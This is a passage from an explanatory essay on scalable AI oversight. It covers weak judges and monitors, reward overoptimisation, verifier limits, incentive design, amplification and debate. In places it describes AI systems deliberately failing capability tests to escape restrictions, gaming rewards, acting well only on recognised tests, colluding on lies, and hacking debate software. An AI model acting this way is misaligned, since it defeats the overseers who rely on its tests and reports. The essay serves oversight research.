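| Information | Show the same overseer more evidence |
| Time | Give the same overseer longer, or fewer outputs to check |
| Specification | Tell the same overseer exactly what to look for |
| The system's incentive to hide | Stop using the verdicts to reward or restrict the system |

The last change is the hardest to make, because the system has to believe it. A shortage of time can also turn into a shortage of ability. Chan and colleagues point out that people who hand their research over to AI may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors.

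An overseer's information can matter more than its ability. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked an AI assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give the cost. A model that judged the reply on its own found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the same judge also had the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. Even a more able judge couldn't have found this mistake from the reply alone.

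Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of bad outputs that a judge flags and the share of good outputs that it does not flag, so guessing scores 50%. On one set of labelled claims, the best judge without the source material scored 58.7%, and the worst judge with it scored 77.5%.

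Acting on an uninformed judge's advice can be worse than having no judge. Kumar and colleagues tested how well a model followed instructions, and its first answers met 84% of the requirements. After the model revised them on the advice of a judge that didn't know the instructions, the answers met 70%. When they told the model to revise without any advice, its answers met 87%.

### Monitors that don't know what to check

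Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, separated these limits under more controlled conditions. Language models acted as monitors and had to decide, from the record of a conversation, whether an assistant had given one customer another customer's data. Let P₀ be the probabilities of the possible records when nothing has leaked, and P₁ the probabilities when something has. For any monitor,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV(P₀, P₁)

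TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two kinds of record look exactly alike and 1 if they never do. Suppose a customer asks for their delivery address and the assistant gives one that could belong to anyone. TV is then 0, and even a perfect monitor can only guess. If the assistant instead gives a blood type, something has obviously gone wrong.

When TV was 0, the nine models Xu tested scored about 50%, as they had to. When TV was 1, a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged only 60.9%. Xu then added one sentence telling the models to check whether the value was the right kind for the question. The average for the seven models in this comparison rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to 100%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from the specification. Ability might explain the remaining 16 points. All nine models were well behind the best models of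 late 2026, which might not need the hint.

Another of Xu's experiments shows that testing one factor at a time can mislead, because a factor may have no effect while another is missing. To detect a leak that looks innocent, a monitor can compare the record with a second run of the same request in which the other customers' data are different. Monitors with a rule for comparing runs, but no second run to apply it to, scored 50.4%. Monitors with the second run but no rule scored 65.8%, and those with both scored 90.0%. The rule therefore added 24.2 points when monitors had the second run, but anyone who had tested only the rule would have concluded that instructions don't matter.

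### How selection turns a tolerable judge into the bottleneck

A judge's ability matters more when a system searches harder for outputs that the judge likes. Suppose the judge's score is an output's true quality plus an error, *Q* + *E*. Across all outputs, *Q* follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. *E* is independent of *Q* and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance s². If an output has a score of *t* and a quality of *q*, the error must be t − q, so the probability density of each *q* is proportional to

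exp(−q²/2) · exp(−(t − q)²/2s²)

As a function of *q*, this is another normal curve, so its mean is at its peak. The peak is where q = (t − q)/s², which gives

expected quality at score t = t/(1 + s²)

An output that scores 4 therefore has an expected quality of 2 if *s* is 1. If *s* is 3, its expected quality is only 0.4, and the other nine-tenths of the score is error.

A judge with larger errors also gives more scores of 4, so it is fairer to compare judges that choose from the same number of candidates. If each judge picks the candidate with the highest score, the average quality of its choice is as follows:

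| Candidates | Perfect judge | s = 1 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 1.54 |

The worst judge needs a million candidates to do as well as a perfect judge does with ten. Reducing *s* from 3 to 1 raises quality by 0.60 with ten candidates and by 1.90 with a million. A judge that was good enough for a system that produces few candidates can therefore limit a system that produces many.

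More selection still never does harm in this model, because large normally distributed errors are extremely rare. Suppose the judge with *s* = 1 also has a flaw that one output in 100,000, good or bad, triggers, and that adds 20 points to its score. Among outputs that score at least 4, fewer than one in 200 trigger the flaw, and the average quality is 2.2. Among outputs that score at least 8, more than 99.9% trigger it, and the average quality is almost zero, as it would be with no selection.

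Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. An error is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, the expected quality of passing outputs falls back to the average of all outputs as the passing score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper bound, expected quality grows without limit.

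Developers often penalise a model for moving far from its starting point during training. This penalty doesn't guarantee protection against heavy-tailed errors in the reward, because a model can earn a huge average score by giving a wildly overrated answer slightly more often. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to be light-tailed. But their result that the penalty works for light-tailed errors also requires those errors to be independent of quality, which they think is unlikely in practice.

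### Overoptimisation

When training keeps raising a model's score while its true quality falls, researchers call it *overoptimisation*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it with a large reward model standing in for human judges, and smaller reward models that learned from its preferences. As training against a smaller model's scores continued, the large model's score rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve as

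R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the true reward and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the model from its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the judge's size and training data. R peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a developer who knew α and β would know when to stop training. The 2024 study found that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

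Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of data the judge has learned from. They assumed that the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution, and proved that

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the standard deviation of true quality, *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows, *M* is the number of comparisons between responses that the judge has learned from, and *p* is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given request. Whichever term inside the braces is smaller is the binding limit. If *K* is already the larger one, further training can't raise this limit, but more comparisons can. The improvement is slow, though. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm, so the gain rises by only about 41%. In experiments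 with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth and judges of up to 4 billion parameters, the predicted square root of log M fitted the results closely.

Optimising against an imperfect judge doesn't always make quality rise and then fall. A judge that overrates every output by the same amount, for example, still ranks them perfectly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

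*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an attempt to train a model in legal reasoning in which performance appears to have declined immediately. Between steps 15 and 45, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 separate questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 of 320 test questions and from wrong to right on only four. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

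### The ceiling on repeated sampling

Users can also apply selection without any training, by sampling answers until a verifier accepts one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that false positives put a ceiling on this method. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a right answer after at most *N* attempts at a question:

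τp/a · (1 − (1 − a)ᴺ), where a = τp + f(1 − p)

The model is right with probability *p*. The verifier accepts right answers with probability τ, wrong ones with probability *f*, and answers overall with probability *a*. The fraction τp/a is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the rest of the formula is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer.

The earlier model is right 10% of the time, and its verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The chance of success is 8% with one attempt, 20% with five and never more than 23%. Training on the accepted answers could get past 23% because, unlike sampling, it changes the model. A verifier that accepted only 3% of wrong answers would raise the ceiling for sampling to 75%.

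Stroebl and colleagues had models write short programs until one passed a standard set of tests, then checked the programs with far more thorough tests. Some weaker models, even with unlimited attempts, could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When wrong programs that passed were treated as harmful, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and programs that pass on hard problems are more likely to be wrong.

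Fixed tests also miss a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes. On one of the same sets of tasks, Iyengar found that the standard tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Yet Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. Both can be true, because a weaker model writes more wrong programs to begin with. Suppose right programs always pass, and that the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. At Iyengar's rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would then be wrong, but only about 3% of the strong model's. Someone overseeing the stronger model would have fewer mistakes to catch, but would catch a smaller share of them.

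Recalibration can sometimes solve this. Of 19 reward models that scored answers to mathematics problems, 16 passed more of a stronger model's wrong answers than a weaker model's. The difference disappeared when Iyengar adjusted the passing score so that 90% of each model's right answers passed. Tests that a program either passes or fails can't be adjusted this way.

Adding more judges may not help if they make the same mistakes. On the same mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict made almost no difference on those problems, but raised the success rate on difficult science questions by up to 4.8 percentage points.

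### Requisite variety

Some people argue that a weak overseer must fail whatever the task. They often appeal to the *law of requisite variety*, which Ashby, the psychiatrist who proposed the learning chess machine, published in 1956. If a controller has to deal with ten different situations, it needs enough variety to respond appropriately to each, as *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) explains. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) measures variety as the logarithm, in base 2, of the number of distinguishable possibilities. The law is then

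variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

With 16 possible disturbances and four responses, at least four outcomes remain possible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) includes the law among mathematical results that limit how far people can control AI. Control might seem impossible because a superhuman system could do more things than its overseer could respond to one by one.

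But the law assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes if the controller's response stays the same. That isn't true of a fuse. Many different faults can cause too much current, and the fuse responds to all of them by cutting the power. An overseer that can reject any output and fall back on a safe default is in a similar position. It doesn't need a separate response to every trick, but it does need to recognise when something may be wrong.

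According to a related theorem by Ashby and Roger Conant, the best possible controller must contain a model of what it controls. This also demands less than it seems to. Kumar and colleagues explain that the "model" only has to separate situations that call for different responses, and a fuse has just two of these. They based their predictions about judges on Ashby's theory, but only 32 of the 81 they tested met the standard they had set in advance, so the theory is a poor guide to how large the effects will be.

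The law is a more serious problem when there is no safe default. Switching off an aircraft's controls in mid-flight doesn't make it safe, so its overseer has to steer, and needs a suitable response to each kind of trouble. Even when rejecting outputs is safe, an overseer that rejects everything it can't judge loses much of the benefit of a stronger system.

Responses also have to be available in time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes what a controller can do from what it will do, and only the second counts. A committee that could shut down a system but takes a month to meet is little use against a fault that does its damage in an hour. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a single audit can't be enough for AI agents that keep producing new behaviour, though it describes this as an application of the law of requisite variety and not a proof. None of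 these requirements is about intelligence as such, since a long enough list of faults and remedies has plenty of variety without any intelligence.

### Governing through incentives

People often rely on others who know more than they do. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. The principal, such as an employer, can't observe everything the agent knows or does, but can still influence the agent by rewarding results or restricting choices. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) extends the theory to AI systems whose abilities and aims are both unknown. Its central assumption is that a system can hide an ability, by deliberately failing a test it could pass, but can't fake an ability it lacks.

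Suppose a company tests its models and uses the scores to decide how much each may spend without approval. If more capable models are also better aligned, the company wants to give them more freedom, and weaker, less trustworthy models can't score high enough to get it. In the simple setting that Bergemann and colleagues analyse, the company does as well as if it already knew each model's abilities and aims. If more capable models are less well aligned, the company wants to restrict the models with high scores, but those models can score low on purpose. The company can then do no better than set the same limit for every model, so the tests are useless. A more skilled examiner would help only by making deliberate failure harder.

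Bergemann and colleagues also describe a weak monitor that controls a stronger system through rewards. Imagine a purchasing system that knows how much coal a power station needs, θ tonnes, but prefers to order *b* tonnes too many. If it orders *a* tonnes, its own payoff is −(a − θ − b)². The monitor doesn't know θ, but it knows *b*, perhaps from reading the system's reasoning. It charges the system 2b points per tonne, so the system maximises

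−(a − θ − b)² − 2ba

Setting the derivative to zero gives a = θ, so the system orders exactly what the station needs, although the monitor couldn't have worked out that amount.

This depends on the points motivating the system and on the monitor knowing *b* exactly. The monitor may also be biased. If it wants the station to order *w* tonnes too many, it can set a charge that makes the system do so. Bergemann and colleagues found a way to prevent this if the designer knows a limit on the monitor's bias. The designer gives the monitor a fixed menu of reward schemes. Every scheme except the right one sometimes gives the system an incentive to take an extreme action that the monitor would strongly oppose.

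But an honest mistake by the monitor has the same effect as a dishonest choice. In the model, the correct action is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so a monitor that misjudges the system's bias by 0.1 would trigger an extreme action 10% of the time. The method therefore works better with a biased monitor than with an inaccurate one.

Incentives can replace skill only where the overseer can measure what it rewards. If it can measure exactly what the system did and in what circumstances, it can set a suitable reward for every combination. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that rewards are futile if the overseer can measure neither. They describe their examples as deliberately simple, and real systems may not have the stable preferences that the examples assume.

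### When a weaker overseer is enough

A weaker overseer can be enough if its evidence separates good work from bad, it knows how to read that evidence, and it can refuse doubtful work without giving up too much. It must also rarely accept bad work, including work that a system has selected for its appeal to the overseer. A certificate can meet most of these conditions at once. Without one, the overseer may still manage if it can measure results soon and undo mistakes.

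A weaker overseer is not enough when it lacks the skill to recognise bad work and has no certificate or measurable result to rely on instead. Stronger selection then makes the problem worse, especially if the overseer's errors are systematic. Having more outputs to judge also makes it worse, unless the mistakes that get through are as harmless as spelling errors.

If good and bad behaviour produce identical evidence, a stronger overseer can't tell them apart either, and only better evidence can help. Many tasks are limited by both the overseer's ability and the evidence. The woman who knows only school arithmetic might approve a pension plan with ruinous fees that an accountant would notice, so her ability is a binding limit on that part of the job. Neither she nor the accountant can tell from the plan what the markets will do over the next thirty years.

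## What amplification and debate assume

An overseer who can't judge a system's work could ask other AI systems for help, but would then have to judge the helpers. Three proposals from 2018 are meant to avoid this problem by building hard judgements out of easy ones.

### Iterated amplification

Some tasks have no verifier, and people do them too badly to teach them well. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. People's opinions may be far from the best choice, and it could take ten years to find out how well a design works.

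Their method, *iterated amplification*, repeats two steps. Amplification makes a person more capable by providing several copies of the current model as assistants. Distillation then trains the model to give the answers that the person and the copies reached together, but without the assistance. Suppose the question is whether to build a tram line or bus lanes:

1. The person splits the question into sub-questions. Which design would be more useful? Which would cost less? What could go wrong with each?
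2. Copies of the model answer the sub-questions.
3. The person combines the answers. This takes value judgements as well as facts, such as whether the tram's extra capacity is worth its extra cost.
4. If the person chooses the tram, training makes the model more likely to answer "the tram" when it sees the original question, with no sub-questions in between.

At first the model's answers are random, so the person can only answer simple questions, such as what a similar tram line cost. The model learns to copy those answers. The person can then use the model's help to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns to copy those answers too. This repeats until the model can compare the total costs of two designs by itself. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

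Suppose training ran in separate rounds, the person always asked three sub-questions, and distillation worked perfectly. The model would match one unaided person after the first round, a team of four after the second, and a team of 29,524 after the tenth.

The loop resembles AlphaGo Zero's, with a person and assistants in place of the tree search. The rules of Go determined who had won, but this loop has no outside standard for which answers are right, only the person's way of splitting questions and combining answers.

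### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training a series of agents with reward models that learn from a person's feedback. The person trains the first agent without help. That agent helps the person evaluate the second agent's work, the second helps with the third, and so on.

Suppose a person wants to train an agent to write fantasy novels. Assessing a whole novel takes so long that the person couldn't give much feedback. But they could first train other agents to help by summarising the plot, checking the grammar and describing how the characters develop, since each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel. With each new agent in the series, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more of it to trusted agents.

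### Debate

In *debate*, two AI systems criticise each other's answers in front of a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the game as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question and state their answers.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A person reads the debate and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

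In one of their examples, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument, but if both debaters always make their best point, that line shows which answer would hold up against the others. After training, a system can give its answer without a debate.

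Debate can also settle questions that would take the judge too long to answer. Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. Bob asks her how many are below 500 and how many above. If she gives the true figure of 95 for the lower half, she has to claim 74 for the upper half, which has only 73. Bob picks the upper half, and Alice has to split it again. After about ten steps, she is defending a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 961 is prime. The judge only has to check her additions and divide 961 by 31.

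If a judging procedure *H* runs in polynomial time and both debaters play perfectly, debate can answer any yes-or-no question *q* of the form

yes ⇔ there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) accepts

Alice chooses x₁, x₃ and so on to make *H* accept, and Bob chooses the others to make it reject. If Alice's choice of x₁ is the only turn, the game can decide the questions in NP, which have certificates. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game can decide all the questions in PSPACE, the same class that interactive proofs cover. Amplification can also reach PSPACE by splitting questions repeatedly.

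Perfect debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake don't exist, and neither does a perfectly distilled team of 29,524 people. In practice the proposals depend on these assumptions:

- Hard questions split into parts that the overseer can judge.
- Small errors don't grow when someone combines the parts.
- Distillation preserves the overseer's aims as well as its skill.
- In a debate, a lie is harder to defend than to refute.
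- The judge is competent enough for the truth to win.
- The debaters really oppose each other.

### Splitting hard questions

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five kinds of puzzle. In one, the model saw a rule for rearranging 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after the rule was applied up to 63 times. To find its position after 20 steps, one can find where it is after 10, and then where an item starting from there would be after 10 more. The model learned the puzzles almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. That other model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of splitting questions and combining the answers.

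In these experiments, however, a hand-written program did the splitting and always received correct answers to the simplest questions. Christiano and colleagues point out that the experiments did not test whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

The research organisation Ought tried something similar with people in 2020, in experiments where each judge saw only one step of an argument. According to Zhang and colleagues, the judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

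A book splits into parts more naturally than an argument does. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarise short passages, then to summarise the summaries, until it had covered the whole book. People could judge each step without having read the book. The results were as good as human summaries for about 5% of books, but they often left out important details or missed the broader context. A detail that seems trivial in chapter 2 may be essential to understanding chapter 30, but someone who sees only chapter 2 has no reason to keep it.

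Christiano and colleagues reply that splitting a task doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only slightly better than one, the model can still learn from something better than itself. Organisations do better than one person despite office politics and conflicting interests, which copies of a model trained only to answer questions needn't have. But much of a strong model's skill may lie in judgements that it can't break into steps. Geoffrey Irving, who helped to invent debate, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that people often guess an answer first and work out the reasons afterwards, and he expects models to do the same. If a model works out its reasons afterwards, checking them may not show why it got the answer right or wrong.

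Splitting an evaluation into sub-questions can also leave something out. If nobody checks whether the fantasy novel copies an existing one, an agent may learn that copying is the easiest way to get a high score. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to evaluate and another look for omissions. Debate depends less on the overseer's ability to think of the right sub-questions, because each debater gains by finding what the other left out.

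### Combining parts that contain errors

Suppose each member of the imaginary team has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake, and the final answer is right only if every member is right. The answer is right 89% of the time after five rounds, when the team has 121 members, but only 4% of the time after eight rounds, when it has 3,280.

Errors don't have to grow like this. If the person asks three assistants the same question and takes the majority answer, an error rate of one in a thousand falls to about three in a million, provided that the assistants make mistakes independently, which copies of one model usually don't. Leike and colleagues leave it open whether an agent's mistakes would lead to larger ones in the next agent, and suggest using varied groups of agents and training some to look for errors. They argue that if the errors stay within a limit, one could show by induction that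 the whole series is trustworthy, with each agent's trustworthiness following from that of the one before.

In the 2018 puzzles, errors grew only a little. The model was always less accurate than the assisted system it was imitating, and that system did slightly worse on questions that needed an extra split, but the model still solved the puzzles well. When answers contradicted each other, the program that combined them could reply with a question mark, which kept some mistakes from passing as answers. An overseer comparing transport designs would find contradictions harder to spot.

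Amplification can also undermine itself if one model both does the work and helps evaluate it. In the comments on Christiano's *Aligning a toy model of optimization* (2019), the researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone would know that training the model to do a task better hadn't made it worse at evaluating. Christiano suggested splitting the training about evenly between the tasks and the evaluation questions. He acknowledged that the model might still sometimes get worse at one of them, and that the evaluation questions keep changing as the model improves.

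### Keeping the overseer's aims

Distillation trains a model to give the same answers as the person and assistants, but not necessarily for the same reasons. The two agents in the maze with red doors, for example, behaved identically in training, but only one had the goal of reaching doors. Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to work quite differently from the team it imitates. They consider this an advantage because splitting a problem into separate pieces can be very inefficient, but it also means that good reasons to trust the team don't necessarily apply to the model.

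The puzzles can't test this assumption, because correct solutions are all that anyone wanted from the model. Irving described a more relevant case to 80,000 Hours. Around 2022, DeepMind trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks. When researchers later trained it to write poetry too, it still avoided racism in factual answers but readily wrote racist poems.

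Irving has disagreed about this for years with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Irving says that by about 2018 Amodei thought a model trained on enough good behaviour would keep behaving well as it became more capable. Some later evidence supports the idea that good traits tend to occur together, as do bad ones. Researchers found that training a model to write insecure code also led it to praise dictators, and OpenAI found that training on good behaviour improved behaviour elsewhere. Irving considers these findings promising but poorly understood, and doubts that they can be relied on for models beyond human level.

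One remedy is to have the assisted person inspect the model as well as teach it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of amplification in which the person and the copies examine the model itself at intervals during training. Christiano suggested in the 2019 discussion that if developers can recognise bad behaviour, they can also search for inputs that cause it. Another participant objected that a deceptive model might behave well on any input it recognised as a test. Both remedies require an inspector who can recognise a bad aim, which is harder than recognising a bad answer.

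### Whether lies are easier to refute

Irving and colleagues say the central claim of debate is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Their first test used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that never saw the whole picture. Two debaters, one always honest and the other always lying, each named a digit and then took turns revealing single pixels, six in total. The judge picked the digit that fitted those pixels better. It recognised 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% with debate. Its accuracy with debate was 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to a particular wrong digit in advance.

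The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them. In later studies, debaters argued in ordinary language. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated questions about long stories. The judges couldn't read the stories, but the debaters could show them quotations. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in *consultancy*, where a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time.

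In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with a debate, compared with 48% without one. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as the central claim predicts.

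Both studies gave the debaters more information than the judge, which isn't the same as more ability. The judge can trust a quotation, as it can one of the pixels, but an argument in advanced physics may contain no comparable evidence. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested mathematics, programming and logic. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with the judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the judge couldn't see the source text, and results elsewhere were mixed.

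These debates were also short. Irving says that when current models argue back and forth, their accuracy declines after a few turns, while people can keep a debate going for hours. He concludes that we can't learn much from today's experiments about debates between superhuman systems.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The most serious objection to the central claim came from debates between people. Beth Barnes ran experiments at OpenAI in which human debaters argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Whenever the debaters found a dishonest way to win, the researchers changed the rules to prevent it. According to Irving, the researchers eventually found one they couldn't prevent. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument for a false answer, and neither debater could find the flaw in it.

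The honest debater could say that the argument must be wrong somewhere, but the dishonest one would answer that anyone who knew of a flaw could point to it. The judge had no good way to choose between them, since accepting "there must be a mistake somewhere" would also mean rejecting long arguments that were correct. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

Factoring provides an exact example. Suppose Alice multiplies two secret primes, each about 300 digits long, forgets them, and then claims that the product is prime. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't, but doesn't reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which. If he picks a range, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones. To be sure of catching her, Bob would have to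 factor the number, which neither of them can do. If he guesses instead, his chance of choosing correctly 300 times in a row is one in 10³⁰⁰.

A judge who understood the quick test could reject Alice's claim immediately. Debate can fail when the honest debater has good reasons for an answer but can't put them into a form the judge can check. Amplification has the same weakness, because a person who gives each range to a different assistant will hear that none of them found a factor. Irving thinks any method for overseeing systems beyond human level might run into this problem.

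The problem did not arise in the original theory of debate because the theory allowed the honest debater unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even if the dishonest one has far more. But the debaters must write out the entire argument in a form that people could check. For a large program, they would have to explain why every piece of the code works, and debate was attractive because it could skip most of this.

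### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short debates but gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the *prover*, splits her argument into parts. Bob, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice chooses one part, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits that part further. She gains if Bob's next estimates contradict his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

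Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts that must all be true, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob can say without contradicting himself that the conclusion is false and that each part is 90% likely to be true. Alice gains little by challenging him, because she can't tell where 90% is too high. If neither debater can find the flaw, Alice loses, whereas in the earlier kind of debate Bob lost.

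This creates a new danger that Bob could defeat a sound argument with vague doubts. Suppose the conclusion needs all 100 steps of an argument to be correct, and they are. Bob could claim that exactly one step is wrong but that he doesn't know which. He would then give each step a 99% chance of being right and the conclusion no chance at all. Each 99% estimate is only one percentage point too low, so Alice gains almost nothing by challenging any of them.

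The protocol therefore works only for arguments that are *stable*. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ · ε

and an argument is more stable the smaller ρ is. In the example with 100 steps, ε is 1% and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 100. Now suppose 400 out of 600 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. Overturning the claim means discrediting at least 100 of the 400. If those 100 are picked at random, each of the 400 has a 25% chance of being among them, so ρ is 4. Bob would have to express serious doubt about a great many studies, and Alice could win by challenging him.

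For an argument with *d* levels of splitting, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a prover who knows the answers and has a stable argument can expect to earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. They also proved that for every prover there is an estimator that ensures

prover's average reward ≤ P(the prover's answer is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η

where η is a small error that the estimator can reduce with more computation. A prover that often lies therefore earns less on average than an honest one with stable arguments. This second result holds even if the prover's argument is unstable or obfuscated. When stability fails, the protocol may reject true claims, but it doesn't reward false ones.

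Stability also makes training more practical. With ten parts at each of five levels, a debater who picks parts at random would find a single hidden flaw about once in 100,000 debates. If ρ is 4, the new protocol gives a useful training signal after about a thousand debates.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three researchers who joined the project found and corrected the error. Even in the corrected version, the estimator's computation grows at least eightfold with each extra part, so arguments can have only a few parts at each level. The proof constructs the estimator using a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, which nobody would have, so it doesn't provide a way to train one.

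Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't know how many important questions have stable arguments, or whether another protocol could work without stability. They suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for the mathematical parts and debate for the rest, because mathematical proofs are usually unstable (one bad step can ruin them). Their theorem also assumes that the human judgement in the last round is correct.

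### How good the judge has to be

Irving and colleagues argued in 2018 that above some level of competence, the judge is no longer the main limit on debate, but they didn't know whether people reach that level. They worried about *belief bias*, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what one already thinks. They also worried about long debates in which a judge could follow any three statements but not all hundred.

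Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily style sways judges. They had language models debate which of two suspects committed the crime in a detective story, and asked 369 people to read one debate each and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a bias, such as padding its argument or using jargon or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show an effect for any one style.

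The effect may be larger than in a random sample of such debates, because Liu and colleagues used only versions that had already swayed at least one of six language models. But they simply told the debaters to use these styles, and training that rewarded winning might find more effective ones.

A debater with a weak case has more reason to rely on tricks, and the honest debater would have to learn them too to keep up. This is a reason to doubt that debate rewards truthfulness. Since both sides can use the same tricks, the effects might cancel out if the tricks helped true and false answers equally.

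Judges named the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. However, the study used only four stories, and the order was the same in every debate about a given story, so two of the stories may have been harder. Either way, average accuracy was only about 52%, hardly better than guessing. Judges in the 2023 and 2024 studies did much better, perhaps because they could rely on exact quotations that settled the question.

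There were also signs that judges could improve. Judges who correctly identified the side using a biased style chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for all other judges. Those who said they had concentrated on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who explained their decision. Liu and colleagues note that telling judges to look at physical evidence might not help, since better judges may do so anyway. Irving and colleagues had suggested choosing judges by ability, training them, using majority votes and finding out which kinds of question people can't judge.

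### Whether the debaters really oppose each other

Debate relies on each debater wanting to expose the other, and rewarding one at the other's expense is meant to ensure this. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but rejected the idea because the two could then agree on a consistent set of lies. They also recognised that a capable enough debater might break into the software that runs the debates and arrange for both sides to win forever. Its opponent could win the debate by reporting the attempt, but this safeguard works only if the opponent still cares about winning that debate.

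The debaters also have to be about equally strong, or the stronger one may tell lies that the weaker one can't refute. Using two copies of the same model solves this but gives them the same blind spots, as happened with KataGo in self-play. Both copies could miss the flaw in a certain kind of false argument, which would then go unchallenged even without collusion.

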